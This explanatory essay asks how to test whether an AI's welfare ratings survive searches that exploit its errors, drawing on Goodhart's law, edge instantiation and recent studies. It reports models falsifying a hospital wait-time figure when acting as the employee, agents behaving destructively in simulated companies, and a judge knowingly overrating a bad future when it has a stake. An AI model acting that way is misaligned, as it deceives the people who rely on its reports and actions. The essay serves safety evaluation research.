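# What would count as evidence that an AI's welfare judgments are robust

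## An AI that rates possible futures, and the search that exploits its errors

A language model can read a description of how some people live and rate how good that life is for them. Such a rating is a *welfare judgment*, and an AI system is a *judge* when it gives one. This looks easy in ordinary cases. A current model will rate a famine badly and a cure for malaria highly, and when thoughtful people disagree, it can usually explain the disagreement.

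Problems start when something searches for futures that the judge rates highly. A program can write a thousand descriptions of possible futures, have the judge score each one, keep the best, vary them and repeat. A more capable AI could do the same with plans for the real world and then carry out the highest-rated one. An *optimized scenario* is a future that such a search selects because the judge rates it highly. The rating may be high because the future is good or because the judge is wrong about it.

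The word "welfare" has competing meanings. On one view a life goes well for someone when it is happy, on another when they get what they want, and on a third when it contains certain goods, such as friendship, knowledge or freedom, whether or not the person wants them.

Suppose a search returns a long description of an imagined place, the *contented city*, which is safe and prosperous and where everyone reports near-perfect satisfaction, year after year. A remark about public health in the middle of the description implies that nobody there can form new wishes any more. The city does well on happiness and even, in a hollow sense, on satisfied preferences, because people who cannot form new wishes have few to frustrate. Most people would probably still refuse to move there, and would think a judge that gave it top marks had missed something important.

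### Edge instantiation

A search would return the contented city instead of a pleasant, ordinary one because of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of advanced AI, called *edge instantiation*. He argued that for most goals someone might write down or teach to a machine, the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme edge of what is possible, and the person who set the goal would not recognize it as what they meant. His standard example is a machine whose goal is to produce smiles. The designer pictures happy people, but the score depends on the number of smiles and not their size, so the best solution makes each smile as small as possible and fills the available universe with molecular smiley faces.

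The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described the mechanism behind this: when someone maximizes a few features of a solution, the features that nobody constrained tend to go to extremes. In the case of the contented city, suppose the judge's ratings depend heavily on how satisfied people say they are and hardly at all on whether they can still want new things. Because new wishes regularly lead to disappointment, a search that keeps raising reported satisfaction will eventually reach descriptions in which people no longer want anything new.

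The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a broader term, *perverse instantiation*, for cases in which a machine satisfies the wording of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, describes a narrower problem, in which a designer picks a goal because the best option they can think of is a nice one, and overlooks another option that scores higher and is not nice. Edge instantiation is narrower still, because it predicts that the overlooked option will be a strange one.

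The entry gives a real example. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI should maximize its gain in compressing the data it senses, and he expected this to lead to science and art. In the questions afterwards, Yudkowsky said that the AI would score far higher with a device that encrypts long, regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The data look random before the key arrives and compress to almost nothing afterwards. Schmidhuber had looked for high-scoring options among the things he already valued, as people naturally do.

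Schmidhuber's goal was a simple formula, whereas a judge learns its concept of welfare from a vast amount of human writing, which ought to help. But Arbital's entry extends the warning to learned goals, because a big, complicated learned function may still have its maximum somewhere nobody foresaw. Patching the judge may not help much either. If developers teach it to mark down cities whose residents cannot form wishes, the next winner may be a city whose residents freely form new wishes, but only for things they already have. This argument relies on examples, most of them imaginary, and Yudkowsky himself offered it as a hypothesis that simple patches would keep failing.

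### Goodhart's law

An older and less exotic version of the worry is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways in which this happens. In the *regressional* variant, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone: height does go with ability, but the tallest candidates will rarely be the best players. Applied to the judge, this means that top-rated futures will on average be somewhat worse than their ratings, which no inexact measure can avoid. In the *extremal* variant, selection pushes into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds, and this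 is the one that fits the contented city, a place unlike any whose inhabitants' lives the judge has learned about. The *adversarial* variant needs another agent with goals of its own, such as someone who writes a description in order to win a high rating. (Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a *causal* variant, in which acting on the measure cuts its link to the goal, as when a teacher raises grades by changing them.)

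### One million futures

Even if a judge rarely makes errors, most of the futures it rates highest can be bad. Suppose a search considers 1,000,000 candidate futures, of which 10 are excellent and the rest are bad. The judge gives all 10 excellent futures the top rating. It also gives the top rating to 1 in 10,000 bad futures, an error called *false acceptance*. About 110 futures then share the top rating, and about 100 of them are bad. Someone who picks one of them at random has about a 91% chance of picking a bad future, although the judge rates 99.99% of all the candidates correctly.

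In general, if *g* is the share of excellent futures among the candidates and *f* the share of bad futures that the judge wrongly passes, then the share of excellent futures among the top-rated is

g / (g + f(1 − g)).

The same arithmetic applies to screening for rare diseases, where most positive results can be false even when the test is good. The share of false positives depends on how *f* compares with *g*. For nine in ten of the top-rated futures to be excellent, the judge would have to pass only about 1 bad future in 900,000. If excellent futures were common, the problem would nearly vanish. With 100,000 of them in the million, the original judge would pass about 90 bad ones, fewer than one in a thousand of the top-rated futures.

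The errors are also easy to overlook. Testing this judge on 100 bad futures has about a 1% chance of revealing even one false acceptance, and testing it on 10,000 has a 63% chance. A search through a million will almost certainly turn up dozens.

This argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the search picks candidates without using the judge's scores. A search guided by those scores can find mistakes far rarer than 1 in 10,000, though it may also find excellent futures faster. The second is that the judge's errors are as large as possible, so that bad futures get top scores. If the judge overrated bad futures by only a few points, none would reach the top. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies this question in a simple model where the measure equals the goal plus an error. When the errors follow a normal distribution, in which very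 large errors are extremely rare, Goodhart's law holds only weakly. When large errors are more common, particularly when they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, so optimizing the measure harder does harm. The size and frequency of the judge's worst errors are therefore a much better guide to what a search will find than its average error.

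### How little error is enough

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove results of the same kind without assuming a particular error rate. In their setup, researchers train an agent until its values disagree with human values on at most a small share of all possible states of the world, then let it optimize without limit. Values run from 0, the worst imaginable outcome, to 1, the best. If people regard no state as perfect, a single error can lead to the worst state. This happens when the agent scores that state 1 and every other state correctly, even if it is right about 999,999 states out of a million. In their smallest example, an agent controls two railway switches, which gives four possible settings. It agrees with people about three of them but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide.

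If people regard some states as perfect, an agent has to make more errors to be fatally wrong, because it must misjudge all of those states and one more. With 10 perfect futures in a million, that takes 11 errors, and the judge in the calculation above makes about 100. That judge still isn't "catastrophic" by Cross and colleagues' definition, which requires every possible optimizer to end badly, because it rates the 10 perfect futures correctly. About 110 futures therefore tie for the top rating, and the outcome depends on how the search breaks the tie.

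An agent can also go wrong while caring about everything that people care about. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that, like its owners, values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction, but trades one against the other at a different rate. Its favourite outcome may be a huge number of meals that nobody enjoys. A judge could make the same kind of mistake about the contented city. It might count the residents' inability to form wishes as a loss and still decide that so much satisfaction makes up for it.

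These proofs show that bad value functions exist within the permitted error, but not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. For worlds that vary continuously, their proof adds a thin spike to the human value function at its lowest point, and they call the result "not particularly natural". With a strict enough test, they expect the most natural candidates to be well aligned. Their companion post, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, explains why it is hard to put a probability on a bad result. The obvious approach is to treat simpler value functions as more likely, but the probability can then be arbitrarily high or low, depending on the language used to measure simplicity. The post also mentions that a guaranteed limit on the agent's largest error anywhere would rule out the most severe failures. But a tiny local change can break that guarantee,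 so it is hard to see how anyone could enforce it everywhere.

### The ideal cat

Many people find this too pessimistic. If a model has really learned what welfare is, the world it rates highest might be a very good one, just as one might hope that the image a classifier rates most cat-like looks like a cat. Recent progress has strengthened this intuition. The forum post *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that ten years ago nobody could convey to a computer what they meant and wanted, and that people now can.

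Image classifiers can at least be tested, and the first results were bad. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that neural networks would place in a given category with high confidence. They easily found pictures that no person could recognize, some resembling television static, which the networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence.

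In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) later worked with CLIP, a family of models that score how well an image matches a text. When they adjusted pixels directly to raise the score, they got the usual noise. They then built each image as a sum of layers, from a single pixel up to the full 224 by 224, and adjusted all the layers at once, adding small random shifts and some noise along the way. With the same models and no further training, this method produced recognizable volcanoes and winter streets. Fort and Whitaker conclude that the images matching a given description include natural pictures as well as noise, and that the search method determines which kind turns up. This supports the hopeful side, because the model's concept contained a good picture all along. But the model's score was not enough to distinguish the good picture from the noise, and the restriction to natural-looking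 images came from the people who designed the search.

That sort of restriction does not remove the errors, either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four classifiers that their developers had trained to resist small malicious changes to an image. They used an image generator to search among fairly natural pictures for ones that two classifiers would confidently put in different categories. Sixty people then chose between the two categories for a total of 1,008 such images. Each classifier matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

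The first of those figures sounds worse than it is. On every image exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with any given person, so the average across the four had to be 50%. What the experiment could have shown, and did not, is one classifier that sided with people more often than its rivals. More informative is the result for 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, against 81.3% agreement between one person and another. So the errors carried over in part to models that nobody had searched against. And these pictures were not static: people mostly agreed about what they saw. In that respect they resemble the contented city, which reads like a sensible description and has something wrong with it. (Some worlds might seduce human inspectors as well, which is a harder problem.)

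It is uncertain how far evidence from image classifiers applies to welfare judgments. Unlike an image classifier, a language model can reason about a description before rating it.

### Is value fragile?

To say that human value is *fragile* is to claim that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values leads to a world that is nearly worthless by the right ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives the argument as follows. Two sets of values may agree well across the limited range of options that anyone has looked at, but the agreement breaks down across the far larger range that an extreme search covers. A top score on the wrong values then carries no information about the right ones. One should therefore expect the winning option to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, and most of those are worthless.

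Carlsmith accepts a broad version of this for an AI that optimizes the long-term future extremely hard, but he is less impressed by the existing arguments for it. He has yet to see the theory worked out rigorously, and he finds Russell's remarks and similar ones by Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares "notably insufficient". The standard reasoning also seems to prove too much, since it implies that small differences between two people's values would lead to equally bad results, which many find hard to believe. He grants, however, that AIs differ from people far more than people differ from each other. The claim also looks false for some values, since someone who mainly wants the world to contain no suffering could be fairly content with a universe of paperclips.

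Carlsmith's most useful distinction here is between recognizing unusual cats and creating the most cat-like image possible. Recognition tolerates a somewhat alien concept of a cat, as long as the concept gives the right answer on the pictures that come up. Creating the most cat-like image relies more heavily on the concept, so small flaws matter more. Carlsmith hopes that much of AI safety will resemble recognition, with an AI that rejects clearly unacceptable actions and never tries to maximize acceptability. A welfare judge could work that way if people used it to veto plans that came from elsewhere. This protection is incomplete because whatever produces the plans may still search out bad ones that the veto misses, which Carlsmith counts among the main difficulties for his approach.

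Carlsmith also points out that there are two ways to get a model's ideal cat. One can ask for a picture in words, and current systems then return quite reasonable cats, or one can search for the input that maximizes the network's cat score. He leans towards the search as the better test, because people don't necessarily know what tastes best to them, though he thinks the question is conceptually unclear. The two methods could also give different answers for an AI that judges welfare. It might describe a wonderful city as one where people go on wanting new things, but give the contented city a higher score.

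So a judge may understand welfare well by everyday standards and still fail under search. Whether it does depends on how rare its worst errors are compared with excellent futures, and on how extensive the search is and what method it uses. High accuracy on ordinary descriptions cannot settle this, because the judge with 100 bad futures among its top 110 is also highly accurate on those descriptions.

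## What a claim of robustness has to state

Every judge withstands some searches and fails under others, so calling one robust means little until the claim names the search. A claim that a test could refute looks like this: against attackers of class *A* with budget *B*, judge *J* falsely accepts at most a fraction *ε* of the scenarios that reference standard *R* calls bad, with a stated confidence. An *attacker* is any person, program or training process that searches for scenarios the judge gets wrong, whether or not it intends to, so a program that just looks for high scores counts as one. The *budget* limits how much the attacker may search. The *reference standard* is whatever the testers check the judge's verdicts against, for instance a panel of people. In symbols, the claim is that for every attacker *a* in *A*,

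P(*J* accepts *x* | *R* calls *x* bad, and *a* found *x* within budget *B*) ≤ *ε*.

With the contented city in mind, a developer might fill in the slots as follows.

| Slot | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge *J* | One version of one model with a fixed prompt, which reads the whole description, reasons about it and gives a score from 0 to 100. A score of 80 or more means acceptance. |
| Attackers *A* | Programs that use a language model to write and vary descriptions of cities, and that see the judge's scores but not its inner workings |
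| Budget *B* | 10,000 scored descriptions per search |
| Reference standard *R* | The majority verdict of a panel that has read the full description and discussed what the remark about public health implies |
| Fraction *ε* | 1% |
| Confidence | 95% |

To test this claim, the developer could run 300 independent searches, each returning the highest-scoring description it can find of a city that the panel would call bad. Suppose the panel confirms that all 300 cities are bad and the judge accepts none of them. If the true rate at which such searches find a bad city the judge accepts were 1% or more, the judge would pass this test at most 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), which gives the claim its 95% confidence. If the judge accepted even one of the 300, such as a contented city with a score of 96, the test would no longer support the claim. The 95% also accounts only for chance variation among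 searches like the ones the developer ran. A cleverer program in the same class could find bad cities that the judge accepts much more often.

The fraction *ε* is the share of bad scenarios that the judge accepts, not the share of accepted scenarios that are bad. The judge in the million-future example has an *ε* of only 0.01%, yet about 91% of its top-rated futures are bad. The value of *ε* also depends on what counts as one attempt. If each search tries 50,000 bad descriptions at random, that judge's *ε* is 0.01% when every description counts as an attempt, but more than 99% when every search does, because a search succeeds if the judge accepts even one of its descriptions. The rules also have to require a result from every search, since an attacker allowed to omit its failures will report only successes.

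A claim of robustness has to describe the judge as exactly as the attacker, because a model's verdict can depend on how someone asks for it. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four language models stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. They varied the instructions for 1,200 of these stories and edited versions of them. Two prompts that prescribed a fixed set of verdicts led to the same answer 67.6% of the time. When they added a third prompt, which contained just the story, all three led to the same answer in only 35.7% of cases. The lower figure is partly noise, because another model had to sort the free-form replies into five verdicts, and two people who did the same sorting agreed only 66.1% of the time. The models are also old. Still, testing a judge with one prompt doesn't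 show that it is robust when deployed with another.

The reference standard matters just as much. Readers who skim past the remark about public health may love the contented city, and if their verdict is the standard, the judge's top marks are not an error.

### Rejecting too much

A judge that rejects everything strange would pass the test above. It would reject the contented city along with every good future that looks unfamiliar. Rejecting a good future is a *false rejection*. The claim must therefore also state that the judge rejects at most a fraction *η* of the scenarios that are good by the reference standard. Those scenarios have to include strange ones, because a judge that rejects everything unfamiliar would still accept pleasant ordinary towns.

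One way to get suitable cases is to write a twin for each bad scenario. The contented city's twin is just as safe, prosperous and satisfied, but the remark about public health now implies that residents form new wishes all the time. If the judge rejects both cities, it has probably reacted to the near-perfect satisfaction and not to the loss of wishes. (The panel would first have to call the twin good, and some members may find it hard to believe.)

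The two error rates work together. If *g* is again the share of excellent futures among the candidates and all the rest are bad, then a judge that just meets both limits accepts a set of futures in which the excellent share is

g(1 − η) / (g(1 − η) + ε(1 − g)).

If the developer raises the passing score in the million-future example, the judge might accept 1 bad future in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, but also reject 9 of the 10 excellent ones. It would then accept about two futures, one of them excellent, so the chance that an accepted future is excellent would rise from about 9% to about 50%. A higher passing score helps only when it removes a larger share of the wrongly accepted futures than of the excellent ones. If it had removed nine tenths of both, the chance would not have changed.

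The harm from a false rejection depends on what happens next. It is small if people use the judge as a veto and have plenty of other plans. But if every rejection leaves things as they are, a judge that rejects everything lets existing harms, such as famines, continue.

Some judges can also abstain, and a score that leaves out abstentions may make them look better than they are. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a small and a large version of Google's Gemma 4 compare 15,000 pairs of arguments whose quality people had rated. Each model saw each pair in both orders, and a pair counted as resolved only if the model preferred the same argument both times. On the pairs it resolved, the small model picked the argument people had rated higher 78.5% of the time, and the large one 80.4%. But the small model left 33.5% of all pairs unresolved and the large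 one only 10.7%, so the scores on resolved pairs leave out most of the difference between them. A claim about a welfare judge should therefore state how it treats the scenarios the judge declines to rate.

### Accuracy on ordinary lives

Checking whether the judge is right about real people would be much simpler. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, using the World Values Survey, in which people rate their satisfaction with life on a ten-point scale. They took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries, described each person's age, income, health, sense of freedom and so on to four language models, and asked how satisfied that person was. The models were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, and ordinary regression, a standard statistical method, by 1.37.

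The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers fitted the regressions to most of the survey and tested them on the rest, while the language models had no such training. The language models are also old and mostly small, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below and rose again for people near 10, which matters more here because a search for high ratings leads toward lives near 10. The regressions showed the same pattern more weakly.

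Newer models still have trouble with the extremes. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) ran a similar test in September 2026 with 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories and six recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The models correctly predicted that satisfaction rises with income and varies more among poorer people than among richer ones. But within income groups, their predictions varied 24% to 60% less than people's answers, and the models often misjudged how common very low and very high satisfaction is.

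Some of this compression is expected because the instructions asked for the answer each person would most likely give, and always predicting the likeliest answer produces less variety than real life does. Powdthavee found that regressions compress the spread too. The study measured the spread of predictions, not the error for each person, so it does not show whether newer models have closed the 2025 gap.

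Perfect accuracy on this task would not help a model detect what is wrong with the contented city, because the problem does not show up in what residents say about their lives. They report near-perfect satisfaction, so a model that predicted such reports perfectly would correctly predict a score close to 10.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues found what looks like the relevant blind spot. People who feel free to run their own lives are considerably more satisfied, and all four models gave this too little weight. But the survey measures how free people feel, and people who cannot form new wishes may feel perfectly free.

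In another experiment, which bears more directly on search, the researchers gave the models fabricated research papers claiming, for example, that people who hear unicorn voices every day are more satisfied with life and that people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They then asked about people with traits the papers hadn't mentioned, such as keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. In three of the four models, predictions shifted gradually according to how closely the new trait's wording resembled that of the traits in the papers. When the papers swapped the two effects, the shift reversed. Pataranutaporn and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on surface similarity instead of understanding. That may be too harsh, since someone who believed the papers could reasonably expect dragons to be like dinosaurs. But if ratings do follow wording, an attacker can raise them by describing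 a bad feature in words similar to those used for good features.

The researchers also tried to correct a known error: Claude had overrated life satisfaction in several countries in sub-Saharan Africa. They told it that average satisfaction there is lower than in most regions. Its predictions for those countries improved, though not completely, and its predictions for Latin America changed as well. Patching a judge after a failed test may likewise fix the case that failed but shift ratings elsewhere, so that earlier results no longer describe the judge in use.

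Tests of moral judgment seem more relevant than satisfaction surveys because they measure judgments about what is right, not what people report, but most of them make the task too easy in one respect. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Three quarters of the papers compare the models' verdicts with a reference standard. Almost all of them give the model cases where the morally important features already stand out. The survey found only one that makes the model find those features in a raw stream of information, and only three that test whether a model notices that it needs to know more before it can judge. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) makes the same two criticisms. A current model would readily answer if asked whether a city is good when nobody in it can form new wishes.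 The contented city is harder because its description only implies that nobody can, in a remark about something else.

### Consistency

A judge that gives the contented city 96 points however anyone phrases the description is perfectly consistent, but its score could still be wrong. Consistency tests are popular anyway because they need no reference standard. If the verdict changes when nothing relevant has changed, something is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing which verdict was correct.

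De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues show how much consistency and good judgment can differ. They trained a small Gemma model on 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight answers from the standpoint of a given ethical theory, judged them itself in pairs, and was rewarded for the better arguments. They hoped that a model that argues better would also judge better. They then tested it on material it had not been trained on.

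| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became about twice as consistent when the options were swapped, but it was no less likely to side with the user and did slightly worse on fables. It also became a worse judge of arguments, as its preference depended more often on the order in which they were presented. A short prompt with four well-chosen examples and no training had an even more uneven effect, cutting order-dependent verdicts to 2.1% but raising acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model under pressure to reach a verdict uses the most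 readily available premise, which is the one in the prompt. A description of the contented city supplies such a premise when it presents satisfaction as the measure of a good life.

These are modest changes in one small model, and the researchers trained each version only once. But the same split between consistency and validity appeared in both variants they trained, one with invented dilemmas and one that also applied the reward to the model's private reasoning. The results are better evidence that this split can happen than of how often it does.

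Larger models are not consistent to begin with. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asks for advice on a moral dilemma. They used 200 dilemmas and four leading models of early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Remarks about the weather did not change the advice, but relevant new facts mostly did, as they should. However, changing the order of the arguments for and against an action reversed the verdict in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. This happened mainly when the arguments came in separate messages, and the later one counted for more. Spreading the same arguments over several messages instead of one changed the verdict in 10% to 24% of cases. When the user stated a view, three of the four models moved towards it, by up to 6.5% of the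 scale on average, and adjusted their reasons to match, while Claude did not move significantly.

Tennant and colleagues chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, and they measured only whether verdicts stayed the same. Verdicts on such cases change easily, so these rates probably overstate how often a model's verdict on a plainly bad future would change. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva likewise found most of the instability in ambiguous cases. In their study, consistency under one kind of change was also a poor guide to consistency under another. Small edits to a story changed 7.5% of verdicts, hardly more than simple repetition does, while retelling the same events from a different point of view changed 24.3%.

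In the simulated conversations, Claude resembled the judge that rejects too much in one respect. In dilemmas that an AI agent might face, it responded to new facts that counted against an action but hardly at all to facts that counted for it. This tendency reduces false acceptances but adds false rejections. Tennant and colleagues had no reference standard, so it is impossible to tell whether the tendency was a mistake here.

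Inconsistency in a welfare judge is evidence against robustness. If swapping two paragraphs can change whether a bad city passes, an attacker needs only a few reshuffles to get it through. A good consistency score is much weaker evidence for robustness, especially when developers have trained for it.

### Knowing what is good and acting on it

A system may judge well when asked but not act on its judgment. This possibility is central to a long dispute about what language models' grasp of human values shows. In 2023 Matthew Barnett addressed *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* to people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky and Soares's organization. He distinguished an AI that understands human values from one that cares about them, and both from a function that people can query for the value of any outcome. He noted that understanding alone does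 not provide this function, because an AI that understands human values could lie or say nothing.

On Barnett's reading, MIRI had expected that it would be hard to get a "human value function", as well as to make an AI care about it, because human values are complex and because of edge instantiation. He argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person, and did so openly when asked. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use the answer as an adequate value function. He therefore thought MIRI should conclude that getting the function was easier than it had expected. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

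Under Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thought the hard part was getting human values into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of those values made it harder. He wrote that better prediction helps in the way that smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of doubting that an AI could understand people, and that Yudkowsky was responding to a different argument.

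Barnett accepted a summary of his view that a short piece of code can now point to roughly human values by querying GPT about what is good. One critic objected that an instruction to call a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks that it makes alignment easier. Someone else replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI's own thinking.

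Soares raised the objection that matters most for a welfare judge. He wrote that the hard part is singling out concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", and that nobody can do this just by answering ethical dilemmas as well as an ordinary person. Barnett thought that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people at singling out such concepts. Soares doubted that ordinary people can do so themselves, at least directly and in a form that anyone could connect to a superintelligent optimizer.

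Much of this exchange is about what MIRI used to believe, which hardly matters here. Barnett seems right that a model people can question about welfare is real progress over one that only has the knowledge internally. But he described the problem as specifying a function that is safe to optimize, and the evidence he offered was good everyday judgment. Soares's objection is about the gap between the two. Testers can investigate it by running the search and counting false acceptances, whatever the AI cares about.

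Testers can also check whether a model acts on its own judgments. For *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) wrote 248 short scenarios with the help of two language models and put each one to the model under test in two separate conversations. In one scenario, a hospital will receive a bonus, and Dana in the administration office will keep her job, if the average emergency wait is below thirty minutes, but the true average is thirty-eight. When asked which option Dana should choose, the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently favoured the honest entry. When it was cast as Dana and asked only for the letter of an option, it chose to enter twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

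In scenarios where pressure had some effect on this model, it took the action it had judged wrong about 19% of the time. It did so about 10% of the time in versions without the pressure, so pressure doesn't account for all of the gap between its judgments and actions. Much of the rest is probably because the model could reason before judging but had to act immediately. The difference between the two rates is barely distinguishable from zero when counting majority choices, but it is clearer in the probabilities the model assigned to each option. Reblitz-Richardson also selected these scenarios based on the model's behavior, so 19% is not a general rate.

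Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta, also showed the gap, but the test detected none in three other models. One of these, Tulu 3, starts from the same Llama 3.1 weights and differs only in its later training. So the gap depends on more than a model's knowledge, and developers can influence it. Letting a model reason before it acted also reduced the gap, but mostly by moving the model towards the written rule, even in scenarios where following the rule harmed someone. All five models are small by current standards. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gap between knowing and doing widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents, and that some models that scored well on tests of moral judgment behaved destructively in simulated companies.

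Researchers disagree about how dangerous this is in more capable systems. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards. Carlsmith takes this concern seriously but worries about it less than they do, especially for AIs of intermediate capability.

An AI that would act badly on its own could still be a useful judge, as long as it only rates futures and people decide what to do. But giving a rating is also an action, and a judge with a stake in the outcome could recognize what is wrong with the contented city and still give it 96 points, perhaps only when the score affects a decision. A robustness claim based on test results therefore assumes that the judge rates futures the same way when its ratings affect a real choice.

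## Comparing the AI's ratings with a fresh human panel

The most direct way to check the AI's welfare ratings is to have people rate the same descriptions and compare the results. The comparison provides little evidence, though, if those people helped train the AI, saw its ratings first, or rated only descriptions of ordinary towns.

### Running the test

The developer first recruits people whose ratings are *held out*, meaning nobody has used them to train, tune or select the judge. It is easy to forget that selection counts: if a developer tries twenty versions of a judge and keeps the one that agrees best with a panel, that panel's ratings are no longer held out, and the real test needs new people.

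The scenarios have to be new as well. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) had 374 Americans and four language models rate 30 one-sentence moral scenarios from earlier studies. With the original wording, the correlation between the models' average ratings and people's was 0.97 to 0.99. The researchers then changed a few words in each sentence so that it meant something else, and the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. In one scenario, a person cuts off an elder's beard to shame him. When the purpose was changed to shaving him, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48 on a scale from −4 to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82.

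Part of the drop is statistical, because the original scenarios were all clearly good or clearly bad, while many of the new ones fell in between, where ratings correlate less. The models are also old. But the mistake about the beard is the same kind as missing a remark about public health, and a test on familiar sentences would not have revealed it.

Fresh scenarios can take a lot of work to produce. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 22,451 posts from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts, all written after the training data of the GPT models they tested. They had a model retell each post and kept only the 7.2% of stories that the model no longer recognized as coming from the forum.

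The panel then rates ordinary and optimized scenarios in random order, without knowing which is which or how the judge rated them. A panelist who sees a score of 96 next to the contented city may look for reasons to agree with it, and one who knows that a search produced the city may look for a trick. The ordinary scenarios are the baseline. If the panel and the judge disagree equally often on both kinds, the two probably assess welfare by different standards. Disagreement only on the optimized ones suggests that the search has found errors in the judge's ratings.

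Raters also need a question they understand. For *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, a study of how lay people judge lives, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues asked how well a person's life went for that person, because they doubted that a question about "welfare" would make sense to everyone. The AI should get the same question in several wordings, because its ratings can depend on the prompt. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) used more prompts to repeat an earlier study of a moral dilemma, and found that the original single prompt had made the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models look about a tenth of its actual size.

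Before rating begins, the developer publishes the pass mark, the number of raters and the rules for ties and dropouts. Without a pass mark, the developer could call almost any result good agreement.

Finally, the raters have to answer for themselves. A rater at home can paste the description into a chatbot, and the test then compares the judge with another language model. This would probably flatter the judge. In a study of 500 short moral cases, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, found that three leading models gave the same verdict as each other 91.2% of the time, while people agreed with each other 88.1% of the time. Supervised sessions are safer than a polite request not to cheat. It also helps to ask afterwards whether people in the city can form new wishes, which shows who read the description carefully. (Asked before the rating, the question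 would give the problem away.)

### What a hundred raters can show

Suppose 100 people, drawn at random from some population, read about the contented city and half of them call it good. If *p* is the share who call it good and *n* the number of raters, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which here comes to 9.8 percentage points. The true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%, so the panel cannot tell which side the majority is on. Halving the margin takes about 400 people, and getting it down to 3 points takes almost 1,100. When people mostly agree, a small panel is enough: if 90 of the 100 call the city bad, the margin is 6 points and the majority is not in doubt.

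When opinion is closely split, a panel's majority often differs from the population's. If 55% of the population would call a city bad, a random panel of 101 people will call it good about 16% of the time, and a panel of three about 43% of the time. A test also needs many cities, because rating one city, even with a thousand raters, doesn't show how often the judge fails on others.

Disagreement among raters limits how accurate a judge can appear. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, three people labelled each case. The leading models matched the majority 88.3% to 88.9% of the time, and two raters agreed with each other 88.1% of the time. Whether the models did as well as the test could measure depends on how the disagreement was spread across cases. Suppose the wider population were evenly split on about a quarter of the cases and unanimous on the rest. The majority of three would then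 be random on the split cases, and even a perfect judge would match it only about 88% of the time. But if about 6% of people dissented on every case, the majority of three would almost always be right, and a perfect judge would score about 99%, ten points more than the models did. It is hard to tell these possibilities apart with only three raters per case.

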